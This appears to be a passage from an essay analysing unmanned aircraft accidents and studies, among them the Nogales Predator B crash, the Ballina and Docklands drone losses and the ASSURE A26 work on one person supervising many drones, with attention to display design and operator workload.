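| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the fuel cut-off position |
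| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on the lower display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:35:03 | All data and video from the aircraft stop |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains why the fault was hard to identify. The upper display on the second console showed no engine data, because camera operators do not use it. The lower display showed the engine warning, but as one of several highlighted warnings that were not ranked by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room took it to mean that the satellite link had been lost. Sound had helped people respond to engine failure in Williams's simulated flights, but those flights included few faults that could be confused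 with one another.

The crew wrongly believed that the second console had also frozen, so they switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft climb and follow its lost-link procedure. With its engine stopped, the aircraft could only descend, and it soon dropped below the transmitter's line of sight. It had already shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and the automatic engine restart depended on that link. The NTSB concluded that a pilot who diagnosed the problem quickly should have been able to restart the engine.

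Little in this case suggests complacency. The pilot noticed the frozen screen and the loss of height. The pilot skipped a required checklist, but attributed this to being in a hurry, and had only 27 hours on the Predator B. Most of the pilot's 519 other hours of unmanned flying were on an earlier Predator without that lever, so they would have been little help. The training record also showed that the pilot had not completed the module on airborne handovers.

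The evidence of poor design is much stronger. It includes a similar event almost two years before Nogales that could have served as a warning. In July 2004, the crew of an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, switched consoles after a malfunction and lost the engine in the same way. That pilot used a checklist to restart it.

The organisations had also grown used to the frozen screens. A logbook recorded nine lockups in the three months before the accident, including two on the day of the flight, before take-off. Staff had dealt with these by restarting the system, but this time they swapped circuit cards between the consoles, which the NTSB warned could move the fault to the backup. The staff knew about the fault and flew anyway. This is a different error from failing to notice a fault through complacency, and it needs a different remedy.

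The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Nogales crash as the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room. It listed the lockups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as factors. The statement doesn't mention the displays, although the NTSB called them inadequate in its recommendation letter. Anyone building a database from probable causes would therefore classify the crash as procedural error. FlightGlobal had similarly reported earlier, from preliminary information, that operator error caused the crash.

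The pilot recalled deciding to switch off the transmitter, while the technician recalled telling the pilot to do it. The station did not record conversations, so investigators had no recording to check these accounts against, and the NTSB asked for conversations to be recorded in future.

### Lost links at Ballina and Mount Disappointment

A Vapor 55, a 25-kilogram unmanned helicopter, disappeared from Lighthouse Beach at Ballina, Australia, on 27 September 2016. The pilot had been flying it manually for about seven minutes when the data link failed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) describes how the helicopter waited 30 seconds and then set off for its programmed home position. It did not respond to the pilot's controls, and nobody found it.

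The drone's home position was in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 kilometres to the north. Aerossurance's *Drone Goes Walkabout* (2017) reproduces the ATSB's explanation. The pilot had loaded a picture of the beach into the control software and entered coordinates for two reference points. One was correct, but the other had a northern latitude, the software's default, which in effect stretched the picture across the equator. The pilot then dragged icons onto the picture to mark the route and home position. The icons would have looked right, but their coordinates were badly wrong.

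The pilot and an observer both reportedly checked the latitude and longitude of each waypoint before the flight. Four waypoints were in the northern hemisphere, so their check, whatever it involved, could not catch this error. Another page of the software showed the planned distance and time, which should have looked clearly wrong for a flight along a beach, but the operator's procedures did not include checking that page.

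The data-entry design is the best-supported explanation. A careless check is possible, but the record does not show that the two people checked less than their procedures required. The manufacturer did not want to change the default to south because it thought this could cause problems with pre-flight checks. It may have worried that pilots would become complacent and check less if the software got more things right. That is a poor reason to keep a default that is wrong for every flight in Australia. The operator added stronger checks of entered data instead. The cause of the link failure is still unknown.

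The same procedure failed differently on a Stalker XE that crashed at Mount Disappointment, Victoria, a month later. The ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS, Mount Disappointment* reports that the link dropped out for about five and a half minutes during launch. The autopilot ordered a return, but a coding error produced a spurious command that stopped the aircraft from completing the return. After 11 minutes at the power needed for a vertical climb, the wiring overheated and a main power cable came loose.

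The initial failures were in the software and the wiring, and the operator could do nothing while the link was down. But the high power lasted about twice as long as the loss of contact, so the operator may have missed a chance to intervene after the link returned. That depends on what the station displayed at that point, which the findings on the coding error and the cable do not show.

### The drone shows at Docklands and Vivid Sydney

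On 14 July 2023 a pilot launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne. According to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the pilot soon saw that several drones were out of position and that the control computer was displaying multiple errors. The swarm then began moving automatically to the show area. More errors followed, drones collided, and 427 were lost.

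Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River* reports that the pilot did not know the software could display the wind speed affecting the drones. According to DroneXL (2025), nobody had checked the wind at the height of the show.

The pilot detected the problem from two sources shortly after launch, so the accident was not a failure to watch, but the pilot lacked the information needed to identify the cause. The ATSB called for visual and audible alerts to unusual conditions, which is consistent with a display problem, though the pilot's training also contributed. The operator later changed the crew's roles to reduce the pilot's workload. This suggests the pilot had too much to do, but it is not a measurement of workload during the accident.

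The first accounts were less informative. A briefing released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure attributed the loss to "technical issues", and the operator initially said that all but one of the drones had come down inside the planned show area. The ATSB published its final report two years after the accident.

Explanations of the drone show failure at the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026 are still preliminary. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts write in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that many of about a thousand drones flew out of formation and almost 90 fell into Darling Harbour. People have blamed radio interference, which may be correct, but this is not an investigator's finding and doesn't establish what the pilot could see or do.

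### What working operators describe

Accident files contain the failures that operators did not recover from. Grindley and colleagues instead asked nine pilots for events that had not ended badly, and collected 18. Five of the pilots served in the Royal Air Force and four flew commercially, with an average of 527 hours on medium or large unmanned aircraft.

Besides responding to three faults that the system had not yet reported, pilots stepped in unprompted three times to avoid bad weather, once to avoid other aircraft and twice to correct input errors. Pilots can evidently recover from such errors when they notice them, and an accident database would not include these two.

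Across the interviews, the pilots talked about the indications on their displays more than any other topic. This agrees with the accident evidence, but how often people mention a topic is a rough guide to its importance. The interviewers asked set questions, and pilots on the ground get most of their information from displays, whether good or bad. A second researcher coded about a tenth of the material and agreed only moderately with the first.

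In *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024) asked ten search-and-rescue professionals in Sweden to try a prototype for supervising several drones. Each flew two simulated missions of about ten minutes, one of them with a coloured map overlay showing where a missing person was most likely to be. They reported more trust and less workload with the overlay.

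The study did not test what happened when the overlay pointed to the wrong place, so it is unclear whether the additional trust was justified. An operator who trusted an incorrect map could send every drone to the wrong area. Participants answered only 54 per cent of the situation awareness questions correctly, though some of these were about details as minor as the colour of the last message.

### Refusing the Shadow's automatic landing

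Wilson and colleagues give an example of disuse in service. They write that Army operators reject the Shadow's "highly reliable" automatic landing and land manually instead, following a complicated checklist that leaves more room for error. They give no figures for how many operators do this or how often.

The operators may have had good reasons at first. The automatic landing system had failed in a quarter of the Shadow accidents Williams reviewed, the latest of which happened in 2004. The system may have improved since, but it could still have a bad reputation, especially if new operators learn from older ones. Some operators may also want to keep up a skill they would need if the automation failed.

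The failure rate can't be calculated from that quarter of accidents without the number of landings. Six failures would justify avoiding the system if they occurred in 600 landings, but might not if they occurred in 60,000. Showing that the refusal was a mistake would also require the accident rate for manual landings. If the automatic system crashed once in 2,000 landings and people crashed once in 500, a unit that always landed manually would lose three extra aircraft every 2,000 landings. Neither Williams nor Wilson and colleagues report those rates.

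### How many aircraft one person may supervise

In 2022, US rules required a waiver for one person to operate more than one small drone at a time. A university alliance called ASSURE ran project A26 to help the FAA decide whether to relax this restriction. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte and colleagues, 2022) reports the project's results.

The project examined two kinds of work. In the first, one supervisor in a comfortable office oversaw up to 100 identical delivery drones, each making a separate delivery. In the second, one supervisor near a wildfire oversaw up to 11 drones of different types that had to coordinate as they set controlled fires along a ridge. These numbers are the sizes of the scenarios and do not establish safe limits.

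The supervisors in both were computer models. The original plan included a simulation with human participants, but in September 2021 the project dropped it and expanded the modelling. Researchers can use a model to find out which assumptions matter most, such as how long a supervisor takes to deal with an unexpected event, but they need existing measurements from people to tell whether a bored person would notice the event.

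The published experiments could provide only some of those measurements. Adams and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers and found no field studies of aircraft flying the kinds of missions companies envisage. The experiments involved at most 20 vehicles, a fifth of the number in the delivery scenario. Most participants had no drone pilot's certificate or other aviation experience. Researchers relied heavily on ratings of workload, trust and awareness, and few measured collisions, lost aircraft or breaches of airspace.

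The delivery scenario also assumed predictable weather and reliable communications. Docklands and Ballina show how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose each of 100 drones needs five minutes of help once in every 50 hours of flight. The supervisor then handles two cases an hour, which take ten minutes in total, far below the limit that fan-out would suggest. If a sudden wind puts ten drones in trouble at once, the last one waits 45 minutes for help, probably longer than a small delivery drone could stay in the air.

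Adams and colleagues concluded that the FAA would need answers to further questions before it could write substantial rules for one person supervising many aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. A limit on the number of aircraft per supervisor would need evidence from trained people handling several failures at once, which A26 did not collect.
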